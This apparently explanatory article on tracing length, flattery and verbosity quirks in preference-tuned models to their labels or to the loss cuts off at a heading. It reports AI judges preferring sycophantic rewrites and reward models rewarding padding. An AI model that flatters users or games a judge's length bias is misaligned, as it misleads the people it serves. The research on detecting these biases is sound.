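# How to tell whether a quirk in a preference-tuned language model comes from the data or from the training objective

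## Where a quirk can enter preference tuning

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. People or other models compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to give answers like those marked. Chat assistants get much of their helpfulness from this stage, but they also pick up unintended habits, such as long-windedness, flattery, or giving much the same answer every time. These quirks can come from the comparison data, the training objective, the model as it was before tuning, or some mixture of these. Anyone who wants to remove a quirk needs to know its source, because new comparisons won't fix a problem with the objective.

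Length is the easiest quirk to measure. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, tuned a small language model on two public sets of human comparisons, one of conversations with an assistant and one of summaries of Reddit posts. On average, the answer raters preferred was about 5% longer than the one they rejected in the conversations, and about 8% longer in the summaries. The tuned model wrote answers about twice as long.

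This result could come from the raters' choices or from the loss, the formula that training minimizes. The raters did prefer longer answers, but a lean of 5% may seem too small to explain a doubling in length. The loss might lengthen answers whatever the raters chose, or it might magnify any small skew in their choices, in which case perfectly even labels would have left length unchanged. A programming error could also be the cause. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of the steps in training, and then experiments that change one step at a time.

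### From raw text to a tuned model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and so to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Pretraining on a vast body of text teaches it to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath et al., 2024) explains that a model at this stage does not follow instructions, so developers next train it on curated pairs of instructions and good responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning then usually uses two copies of the fine-tuned model. One is the policy, $\pi_\theta$, whose parameters $\theta$ are adjusted during training. The other is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is frozen, and training keeps the policy from moving too far from it.

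The next stage is collecting preference pairs. In the textbook version, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt and a person picks one, which yields a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (for winner and loser). Real datasets don't always follow this procedure. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses three datasets: WebGPT, where people judged answers to questions; Stack, where preferences were taken from upvotes on a technical forum; and RLCD, where a model wrote the losing answer under an instruction to be unhelpful and no rater compared the answers.

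Turning choices into a training signal requires some assumption about how choices arise. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which every response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2).$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two responses, $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, it has a 73% chance. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

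Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses this assumption in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and its training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the preference pairs. Then the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly PPO (proximal policy optimization), makes high-scoring answers more probable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

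$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts from the data set $\mathcal{D}$ and over answers that the policy generates. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's answers, and it is zero when the two models match exactly. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could produce odd texts for which the reward model's scores are meaningless, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

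### The optimum and the DPO loss

This maximisation has an exact solution for any reward $r$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ gives each response its probability under the reference model, multiplied by an exponential of the reward and divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Two responses with equal rewards therefore keep the same odds relative to each other as before tuning, and tuning preserves the reference model's habits wherever they don't affect the reward.

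The optimal policy depends on the exponential of the reward divided by beta, and this alone can produce amplification, the growth of a small skew in the labels into a larger one in behaviour. Suppose there are only two possible answers, a short one and a long one, which the reference model writes equally often. Raters pick the long one 55% of the time, which under Bradley–Terry means a reward gap of 0.2. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy writes the long answer 55% of the time, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it does so 88% of the time. The formula doesn't favour length, and a preference for short answers would have grown in the same way. Park and colleagues found that models trained with a smaller beta wrote longer answers, as expected from amplification. The same result would be expected if the loss itself favoured long answers, because a smaller beta also lets the policy drift further from the reference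 model.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues took the logarithm of the solution and rearranged it to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly write, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But it is the same for both answers in a pair, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference of their rewards, so it cancels. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown optimum, and what is left of the reward is called the implicit reward of a response:

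$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The margin of a pair, $m_\theta$, is the implicit reward of the chosen response $y_w$ minus that of the rejected response $y_l$. Fitting the labels then means minimising the DPO loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(m_\theta)\big], \qquad m_\theta = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l),$$

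where the average now runs over the preference pairs in $\mathcal{D}$. If training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, every margin begins at zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, so pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly pull hardest. The policy never writes an answer during this training. It learns from a fixed file of pairs.

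Length affects the loss without being an explicit term in it, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens.

### Seven places to look

Preference labels can be skewed even without a careless rater. Some developers build pairs by taking the chosen answer from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in one such set, built with Qwen3 models of 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, the chosen answer was longer in 82% of pairs, and the median difference was 510 characters. In a preference set for a small Olmo2 model, the figures were 55% and 64 characters. A policy trained on the Qwen3 pairs can do well by learning to favor longer answers, but this shortcut is much less useful on the Olmo2 pairs.

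In RLHF, the policy is trained on a reward model's scores rather than directly on the labels, and the reward model can add a bias that the labels lack. Singhal and colleagues removed the length skew from the RLCD data by discarding pairs until the length differences were symmetrical, then trained a new reward model. The correlation between its scores and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The base model also matters. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When the models scored one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom". The researchers found the same split when they trained their own reward models on both base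 models with identical data and settings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives the data a larger role. It reports that reward models and AI evaluators favoured structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1%, and it traces these preferences to smaller skews in the training data.

Developers already adjust the loss to control response length. The DPO variant of Park and colleagues adds a term proportional to the difference in length within each pair. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of released models, describes losses that divide each implicit reward by the number of tokens in the response. If a length-corrected loss shortens the answers, that doesn't prove the uncorrected loss lengthened them, because the same correction would also cancel a bias toward longer answers that came from the labels.

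The code that computes the loss may differ from the published formula. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, examined several popular open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divide the loss by the length of the response, which the PPO objective does not do. (The formula for GRPO, a related algorithm, does include this division.) The division reduces the penalty on each token of a bad answer when the answer is long. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where it does no harm because all sequences have the same length.

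A cruder error involves the special token that ends a response. Training code pads short examples to a common length with filler tokens and leaves the filler out of the loss. If a programmer uses the end token as filler, the code also leaves out the real endings, and the model never learns to stop. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) warned against this practice. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that the supervised trainer of TRL, a widely used library, had this fault until its maintainers fixed it. Models with the fault generated text without stopping at the supervised stage, before preference labels played any part, and analyzing the loss formula would not have revealed the cause.

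Some habits come from the starting model. Observers had credited reinforcement learning with the "Aha moment" of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in which it stops to check its own work. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model behind R1-Zero, and found a fair number of the same interjections before any reinforcement learning. This is unsurprising given the optimum formula, which also means that any claim about what tuning did to a habit requires measuring the reference model first.

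How the model samples its answers matters both during training and afterwards. If a length cap keeps cutting answers off during RLHF, the reward model has to score fragments unlike anything it trained on, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, warns that the scores become unpredictable. After training, the decoding settings affect the model's output. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* points out that AlpacaEval, a common test of chat ability, doesn't prescribe these settings. For the same Llama 3 8B model, one team always took the most probable token and penalised repetition, while another sampled at random with a temperature chosen by search. If two models were tested in these different ways, any difference in how repetitive they were would partly reflect the settings.

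The last place a quirk can enter is the judge. Unlike token counts, flattery and quality have to be judged by a reader, which is often another language model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five such models on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. On a scale where zero means indifference to length and positive scores favour the longer answer, Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, GPT-4o near zero and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges on the MT-Bench questions, but cautions against extending the finding to other tasks or scoring instructions. Pairs built to expose a preference for padding are a harsher test, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Still, a judge that shows no length bias on one benchmark may be biased on another.

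Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with one based only on length. On WebGPT, simulated raters preferred the resulting model to its starting point 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. The raters were not simply preferring longer answers, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text but a win rate of only 48%. Still, the win rate alone could not have shown which of the two rewards a model was trained on.

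### Separating labels from loss by intervention

Because a quirk can have so many possible sources, "it comes from the data" needs a definition that an experiment can test. A quirk is data-driven if it disappears or reverses when researchers change the preference labels but keep the loss. It is objective-driven if it persists with neutral labels and disappears when they change the loss. For length, neutral labels normally means balanced data, in which the longer answer is chosen as often as it is rejected. The comparison is valid only if the starting model, code, sampling settings and judge stay the same in every run.

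In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied why preference tuning makes models write less like people. They trained models to imitate human-written answers, weighted by readers' votes, and then measured the probability that the models gave to unseen human answers. This probability was lower than with equal weights, and it fell further as the weighting grew stronger, whether the weights favoured popular or unpopular answers. Randomly shuffling the weights among the answers to each question lowered it at least as much. Because the quirk persists when the labels are meaningless and disappears when the objective treats all answers alike, it comes from the objective. This happens because, in the closed-form optimum, any reward that varies between answers moves the policy away from a reference model that already matches human writing. The shuffling test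 used weighted imitation, which is simpler than DPO, but DPO on human-written answers showed the same decline when it started from a model already fitted to those answers.

Few quirks will be this easy to attribute to the data or the objective. For the rest, the natural design is a two-by-two experiment that crosses the labels (original or neutral) with the loss (original or altered). Suppose the reference model's answers average 200 tokens and the four training runs give the lengths below. These numbers are invented.

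| | DPO loss | Altered loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 300 | 240 |
| Neutral labels | 260 | 205 |

Ordinary tuning has added 100 tokens, which can be divided up by starting from the run with both changes, at 205. Restoring only the original labels raises the length to 240, so the labels contribute 35. Restoring only the DPO loss raises it to 260, so the loss contributes 55. If these effects simply added, restoring both would give 295. It actually gives 300, and the extra 5 tokens are the interaction, which appears only when the original labels and the DPO loss are present together. The remaining 5 tokens, the gap between 205 and the reference model's 200, come from neither the labels nor the loss. They could come from any of the other entry points, or from chance.

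The subtraction can also start from the other end, at 300 tokens. Changing to neutral labels first removes 40 tokens, and then changing the loss removes 55 more. If the loss is changed first, it removes 60 and the labels remove 35. The factor the experimenter changes first is therefore credited with the 5-token interaction. Splitting the interaction evenly, with 2.5 tokens for each factor, is also a convention and is no more correct than the other two. For an engineer who can replace the labels but has to keep DPO, the relevant effect of the labels is 40 tokens. For one who has already changed the loss, it is 35.

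Whether two causes interact depends on the scale. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a methods article from medical research, notes that two causes can interact on an additive scale but not on a multiplicative one, or the reverse. In the invented example, the original labels multiply length by 1.17 and the DPO loss multiplies it by 1.27, so together they should turn 205 tokens into about 304. The example's combined figure is 300, which is 5 tokens above the additive prediction but about 4 below the multiplicative one.

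These corrections are small, but a quirk can also come almost entirely from the interaction between the labels and the loss. If only the run with original labels and DPO reached 300 in the invented table, and the other three stayed at 205, changing either the labels or the loss would remove the whole effect. By the definitions, this quirk is data-driven because it vanishes with neutral labels, but the engineer who blamed the loss could point out that the same labels would have been harmless with a different loss. Pure amplification would produce this pattern, and it is one possible explanation for the doubling that Park and colleagues observed.

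The shares also depend on the replacements. The 55 tokens measure the difference between DPO and one particular altered loss, and a loss that actively pushed towards brevity would make DPO look worse than it is. Chance matters too. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports a real two-by-two experiment on two software bugs that had weakened supervised fine-tuning in shared libraries. The average test score was 48.3 with both bugs present, 49.1 with one fixed, 53.4 with the other fixed and 54.0 with both fixed. The separate gains add up to 5.9 points, while fixing both bugs gained 5.7, so the interaction is −0.2. Scores varied by 0.2 to 0.9 points across three repetitions of each run, which single runs would not have shown, so that interaction is indistinguishable from zero.

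Studies often omit the fourth run, which combines both changes. On RLCD, Singhal and colleagues started from a model that wrote 59 tokens on average, and ordinary PPO raised the average to 94. It was 82 when they used length-balanced labels, and 72 when they kept the original labels but added a length penalty to the reward. They conclude that reward models are the dominant source of the length bias. But their main comparison changes one stage at a time, so it doesn't show how much the 12-token reduction from balancing overlaps with the 22-token reduction from the penalty.

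## Measuring the quirk and the skew in the preference labels

Before starting new training runs, researchers can compare the size of a quirk with the skew, which is how strongly the preference labels favour it. The size of the quirk is its average level in the trained model's outputs minus its average level in the reference model's, using the same prompts and sampling settings. Researchers can calculate the skew from the preference pairs without training a model.

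### A small skew and a doubled length

The standard example, though now dated, is still the 2024 experiment by Park and colleagues, in which DPO roughly doubled the length of a model's answers. The experiment used Pythia 2.8B, which is far smaller than today's assistants, and two datasets that were already old. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) conversations, the chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit TL;DR summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the lengths of the model's answers fell well outside the usual range for either dataset.

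The size of the skew depends on how it is measured. In HH, the gap of 3.9 tokens is a twentieth of the standard deviation in length, which is about 74 tokens. Lengths vary less in the summaries, where the gap of 2.7 tokens is a fifth of the standard deviation. Measured this way, the skew in the summaries is about four times as large as the one in HH, though the two are similar as percentages (5% in HH and 8% in the summaries).

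The loss depends on which answer won each pair, and neither scale measures that. An average gap of 3.9 tokens could mean that the longer answer won 52% of pairs that differed by about 98 tokens, or that it won 70% of pairs that differed by about 10. Under Bradley–Terry, the longer answer's reward advantage would be 0.08 in the first case and 0.85 in the second. We therefore can't tell from the averages alone how strongly the raters favoured length.

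Still, a model that imitated the chosen answers in HH would write about 80 tokens, so something in training pushed length well past the examples, which suggests amplification. The DPO loss falls as the margin between chosen and rejected answers grows, and nothing in it limits answers to the length of the chosen ones. The overshoot doesn't show that the loss itself rewards length, because the labels in both datasets favoured longer answers.

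Park and colleagues trained models at $\beta$ values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 and sampled 256 answers from each. Answers were longer at smaller values of $\beta$, which fits either explanation. But models trained with a small $\beta$ and a length penalty produced answers about as long as those of the unpenalised model at $\beta = 0.5$, even though they had moved significantly further from the reference model in KL divergence. So distance from the reference model does not by itself make answers longer.

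Park and colleagues then looked for the cause in the implicit reward. For models trained at $\beta = 0.1$, this score had little or no correlation with length on the chosen and rejected answers in the dataset. On answers that the trained models wrote themselves, length explained 30–46% of the variation in the score. They concluded that the implicit reward extrapolates badly and favours length on text unlike the training data.

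The correlation is weak evidence that a learned preference for length caused the doubling, because longer answers will usually score higher under any policy that has changed at all, even one that has learned nothing about length. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and when the policy writes the text, the expected value of each term is proportional to a KL divergence, which is never negative. Each extra token therefore tends to raise the score. As expected, the models with a length penalty showed the correlation too. The test does show that a reward can look neutral on the dataset but not elsewhere.

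### How often an attribute wins

A better measure of the skew is the share $p$ of wins for the response with the attribute, counting only pairs in which exactly one response has it. The log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ give the reward gap that Bradley–Terry would assign to the attribute if nothing else differed, and they are zero when there is no skew.

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) audited MultiPref this way. MultiPref is a public dataset in which four people judged each of 10,461 comparisons. For length, they counted only pairs in which one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. These pairs made up 59% of the judgments, and the longer response won 73% of them. The log-odds of the longer response winning stayed between 0.91 and 1.05 for cutoffs from 1.25 to 3, so the choice of cutoff matters little. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* applies the same kind of count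 to 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which developers used to train the four reward models the paper studies.

| Dataset | Attribute | Win rate when only one response has it | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | At least 1.5 times as long | 73% | 0.99 |
| MultiPref | Markdown formatting | 73% | 0.98 |
| Skywork sample | List-style structure | 65.5% | 0.64 |
| Skywork sample | Jargon | 54.4% | 0.18 |

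Two attributes can be equally skewed in the labels and still change by different amounts in the trained model. When Ferrara and colleagues trained models on MultiPref with DPO, the models' answers grew clearly longer, but their use of Markdown barely changed. One possible reason is that only 26% of judgments compared a response that used Markdown with one that didn't. Another is that long answers often contain headings and lists, so a single vote can count as a win for both length and Markdown even if the rater cared about only one.

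An audit like this finds only what its designers thought to count. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the attributes from the data. The method turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such a list into a few recognisable features, then represents each pair with about four active features out of 32. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature, and a second model checks the description against 300 other pairs.

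They applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, and found preferences that few auditors would have listed in advance. On LMArena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, and many of the refused requests were harmful. In HH, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered it by 14 points, so a model trained on these labels could learn to sound confident. The features recovered only about two-thirds of a trained reward model's advantage over chance in predicting the labels, so they miss some of what a model can learn from them.

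The method also shows which attributes raters had a choice about. If both responses in every pair were equally formal, the labels could not directly measure the raters' preference for formality, however strong it was. A change in the trained model's formality would then have to come from a correlated attribute or from something other than the labels.

Pooling datasets can also hide a skew. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it in HH, so a mixture of these datasets might look neutral on jokes while containing two strong and opposite preferences. Raters within one dataset differ too. In Community Alignment, where people discussed value-laden topics with a chatbot, raters on average preferred lists to paragraphs by a wide margin, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs.

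### Holding quality fixed

A raw win rate doesn't show whether raters liked an attribute or something correlated with it. Suppose raters ignore length and always pick the better answer, and the longer answer happens to be better in 65% of pairs. The longer answer then wins 65% of the time, but it would win only half the time among pairs of equal quality.

Regression is the cheapest correction. For each feature, Movva and colleagues fit

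$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(a + w_z\, z + w_\ell\, \Delta\ell\big),$$

where $z$ measures how much more of the feature response $A$ has than response $B$, and $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in word count. The weight $w_z$ is the feature's association with winning among pairs with the same length difference, and $w_\ell$ absorbs the part that length explains. The constant $a$ allows for a preference for whichever response is labelled $A$.

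This holds length fixed, but not relevance or other aspects of quality. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed sustainability had a predicted win rate 34 points lower, with length held constant. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability, so the raters seem to have been marking down irrelevance. They were probably not hostile to the environment, since three-quarters of them placed themselves at the political centre or on the left. A model trained on these labels could still learn to avoid sustainability where it is relevant because, as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a correlation whether or not the feature caused the raters' choice.

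Rewriting comes closer to an experiment. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* has a language model rewrite an answer to add a single attribute, such as jargon, while leaving the rest alone. The model then rewrites the result to remove the attribute. People compare the two rewritten versions, so any general polish that rewriting adds affects both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per attribute, and the majority vote decided the result.

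Across length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, the correlation between having more of the attribute and being preferred averaged −0.12 for the human judges and +0.36 for the reward model, so people mildly disliked what the model rewarded. Jargon shows why isolating an attribute matters. It had a slight advantage in the Skywork labels, but its correlation with human choices was lower in the rewritten pairs, which isolated it. Answers with jargon may therefore have won in the training data because of their other qualities. This comparison is imperfect because different people made the two sets of judgments, and an isolated attribute is easier to notice. For structure, the correlation was higher in the rewritten pairs, so the people in the test seemed to like lists for their own sake.

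### Human labels, AI labels and AI judges

Language models now supply many preference labels, and they bring tastes of their own. An early comparison is Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*. They showed GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 pairs of conversations from HH and asked which assistant was more helpful. The models mostly agreed with the human label when the person had chosen the longer answer, and much less often when the person had chosen the shorter one. Saito and colleagues measured the difference as

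$$V = P(\text{model disagrees} \mid \text{human chose shorter}) - P(\text{model disagrees} \mid \text{human chose longer}).$$

$V$ was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. The people who labelled HH also tended to prefer longer answers, so $V$ is meant to measure how much more strongly each model prefers them.

Random errors in the human labels can inflate $V$, however. Suppose the longer answer really is better in 60% of pairs, and people mislabel one pair in five at random. A flawless judge would then disagree with people on 27% of the pairs where they chose the shorter answer and 14% of the pairs where they chose the longer one. Its $V$ would be 0.13 even though it has no bias. HH has only one label per pair, so this effect can't be subtracted directly, but the labels would have to be very noisy to account for all of GPT-3.5's 0.428.

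In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, three commercial models judging the rewritten pairs preferred the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. The reward models in the same test were close to the human rate. The test used invented questions with conspicuous flattery added, so the rates won't carry over to ordinary chats. But they suggest that replacing human labels with AI labels could introduce a skew towards flattery.

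The direction of a bias can also change from one generation of models to the next. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, where an answer's length can change without affecting its correctness. For each problem they prepared an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer of about 170 words and a padded correct answer of about 480 words. A reward model that ignores length should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or padded. An older model, built on DeBERTa, favoured the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models favoured it less often when it was padded, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.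 An auditor who assumes that every AI labeller favours long answers may now adjust for length in the wrong direction.

The same biases also distort the evaluation of the trained model. In Park and colleagues' HH run, the standard DPO model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. They suspect that the early peak reflected GPT-4's bias toward long answers more than any gain in quality. When the same model labels the pairs and judges the result, its bias toward length skews the labels and then makes the resulting longer answers look like an improvement.

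Length-controlled scoring is meant to remove this advantage. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) split a judge's win rate into "desirability", which covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information in an answer, which grows with length. In their experiments, length affected the judge's choices through information mass. Their scoring method, AdapAlpaca, therefore compares each answer with a reference answer in the same length range. A regression can also control for length without matched answers, by estimating how the judge's choices depend on the difference in length and predicting the win rate at a difference of zero.

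A length-controlled score shows whether a model's answers are better than others of the same length, but it doesn't measure the quirk. A model that doubled the length of every answer could keep a good score if its long answers compared well with other long ones, so the score has to be reported with a token count. Matching on length also removes credit for useful detail, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more.

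### A bias that every rater shares

Ferrara and colleagues prove that an auditor can't tell whether an attribute deserves its reward or whether all the raters are biased towards it, even with unlimited votes from human raters on pairs that differ only in that attribute.

In their model, each response $y$ has a true reward $r(y)$, and $\delta(y)$ is 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Rater $k$ has a personal bias $b_k$ and votes as though the reward were $r(y) + b_k\,\delta(y)$. Now take any number $c$, add it to the true reward of every response with the attribute, and subtract it from every rater's bias. The chance that rater $k$ prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ becomes

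$$\sigma\Big(\big[r(y_1) + c\,\delta(y_1)\big] - \big[r(y_2) + c\,\delta(y_2)\big] + (b_k - c)\big[\delta(y_1) - \delta(y_2)\big]\Big).$$

Multiplying out the brackets cancels $c$. All values of $c$ therefore predict each vote equally well, so more votes can't help choose between them.

Ferrara and colleagues illustrate this with two copies of one answer, signed "Emily Miller" and "Greg Miller". Suppose every rater favours Emily's copy with log-odds of 1. Perhaps the name adds 1 to the answer's worth and the raters are fair, or perhaps it adds nothing and each rater has a bias of 1. An even split between worth and bias fits the labels just as well. Rewriting an answer to isolate one attribute has the same limit, because it cleanly measures the sum of worth and bias but doesn't show how much each contributes.

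Votes can still reveal how raters' biases differ. If one rater favours Emily's copy with log-odds of 1.5 and another with 0.5, their biases differ by exactly 1, whatever the name is worth. The theorem guarantees that the votes determine all such differences as long as common comparisons link the raters, directly or through a chain of other raters. Disagreement can therefore reveal individual bias, but not a bias that everyone shares. Culture or the job itself might produce a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that distressing working conditions could push many raters' choices the same way, but they have not yet tested the idea.

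We can still trace a quirk to its source despite the theorem. A habit that the labels taught is data-driven whether the raters were wise or prejudiced, because either way it disappears when the labels change. Deciding whether the habit should be removed requires information beyond the votes, such as judgments from people known to be unbiased on the attribute, or a decision about how often the model should show it. An even split is an obvious target for names in a signature, but length has no such target, so calling the raters' preference for longer answers a bias requires a separate judgment about how long a good answer should be.

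## Training on balanced, reversed and planted labels

An audit can show that raters favoured an attribute, but researchers have to train a model on changed labels to see how changing that skew affects it. They can balance the labels, so that responses with the attribute win as often as they lose; reverse them, so that a skew towards long answers becomes a skew towards short ones; or plant a bias of known size. They keep the loss, starting model and training settings the same.

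If a habit remains after researchers balance the labels, it must have some cause besides the skew they removed. Reversing the labels tests whether training moves the model equally far in either direction. Planting a known skew measures how far that skew moves the model.

### Building the datasets

The simplest way to balance labels is to discard pairs. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers, in bins of ten tokens. If, for example, the chosen answer was 20 tokens longer more often than it was 20 tokens shorter, they dropped pairs from the larger group until the two groups were the same size. In RLCD the longer answer was chosen in 63.1% of pairs, so balancing had to remove at least a quarter of them. Reweighting keeps every pair but gives about 1.7 times as much weight to those in which the shorter answer was chosen. The uneven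 weights add only about as much noise as losing 7% of the pairs would.

Matching the whole distribution of length differences is important because matching only the win counts or the average lengths can leave a skew. Suppose the longer answer wins exactly half the pairs, but by 200 tokens when it wins and only 20 when it loses. The counts are equal, yet chosen answers are 90 tokens longer on average, and a reward that rises with length fits these labels better than one that ignores it. If the longer answer instead wins 80% of pairs by 25 tokens and loses the other 20% by 100, the average lengths match, but the log-odds of the longer answer winning are 1.39 rather than 0.

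Developers sometimes balance their data only partly. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes pairs that take the chosen answer from a large model and the rejected one from a small model. Because this favours longer answers, the developers limited the difference in length to 100 tokens in their chat data. A limit like this reduces the differences in length, but the labels still favour length if the longer answer wins most of the remaining pairs.

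Researchers can also train on counterfactual pairs, in which answers are rewritten to isolate one attribute, as in an audit. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o-mini lengthen or shorten answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler. They also had it change the content of answers while keeping about the same length. A classifier then checked whether the meaning had stayed the same.

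In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to make two versions of each pair in a test set. The rejected answer is longer than the chosen one in one version and shorter in the other, while both answers keep roughly their original meaning. A reward model that simply favours length gains accuracy on one version and loses as much on the other. In the original test set, the chosen answer was longer in 59.78% of pairs, so a model that always picked the longer answer would have scored above chance.

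A model that has learned to ignore padding should still prefer detail that helps answer the question. *Judging the Judges* tests AI judges for this by using 25 pairs alongside its padded ones, each containing a complete answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that ignores padding but distinguishes quality should be roughly neutral on the padded pairs and prefer the complete answers in the others. The same pairs could show whether balancing had also taught a model to undervalue completeness.

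Swapping every label in an ordinary dataset would reverse a skew toward longer answers, but the model would also learn to prefer worse answers. Counterfactual pairs that differ only in length avoid this problem. Researchers can also select the pairs in which the shorter answer won, though these may differ from the rest in other ways.

The most thorough way to neutralise labels is to assign them at random. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) includes a control that randomly picks two answers from the same pool and randomly labels one the winner. On average this balances every attribute, including those nobody listed, but it also removes any information about quality. If answers grew longer after such training, a preference in the labels couldn't be the reason. If answers didn't grow longer, the loss might still lengthen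 them when the labels contain a real preference.

Researchers can balance the labels exactly by including each pair twice, with each answer winning once. Ferrara and colleagues did this with copies of an answer signed with different names. The two losses add up to $-\log\sigma(m)-\log\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin of one copy over the other. This sum is smallest at $m=0$, when the ratio of the two copies' probabilities is the same under the policy as under the reference model.

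### What balancing did to length

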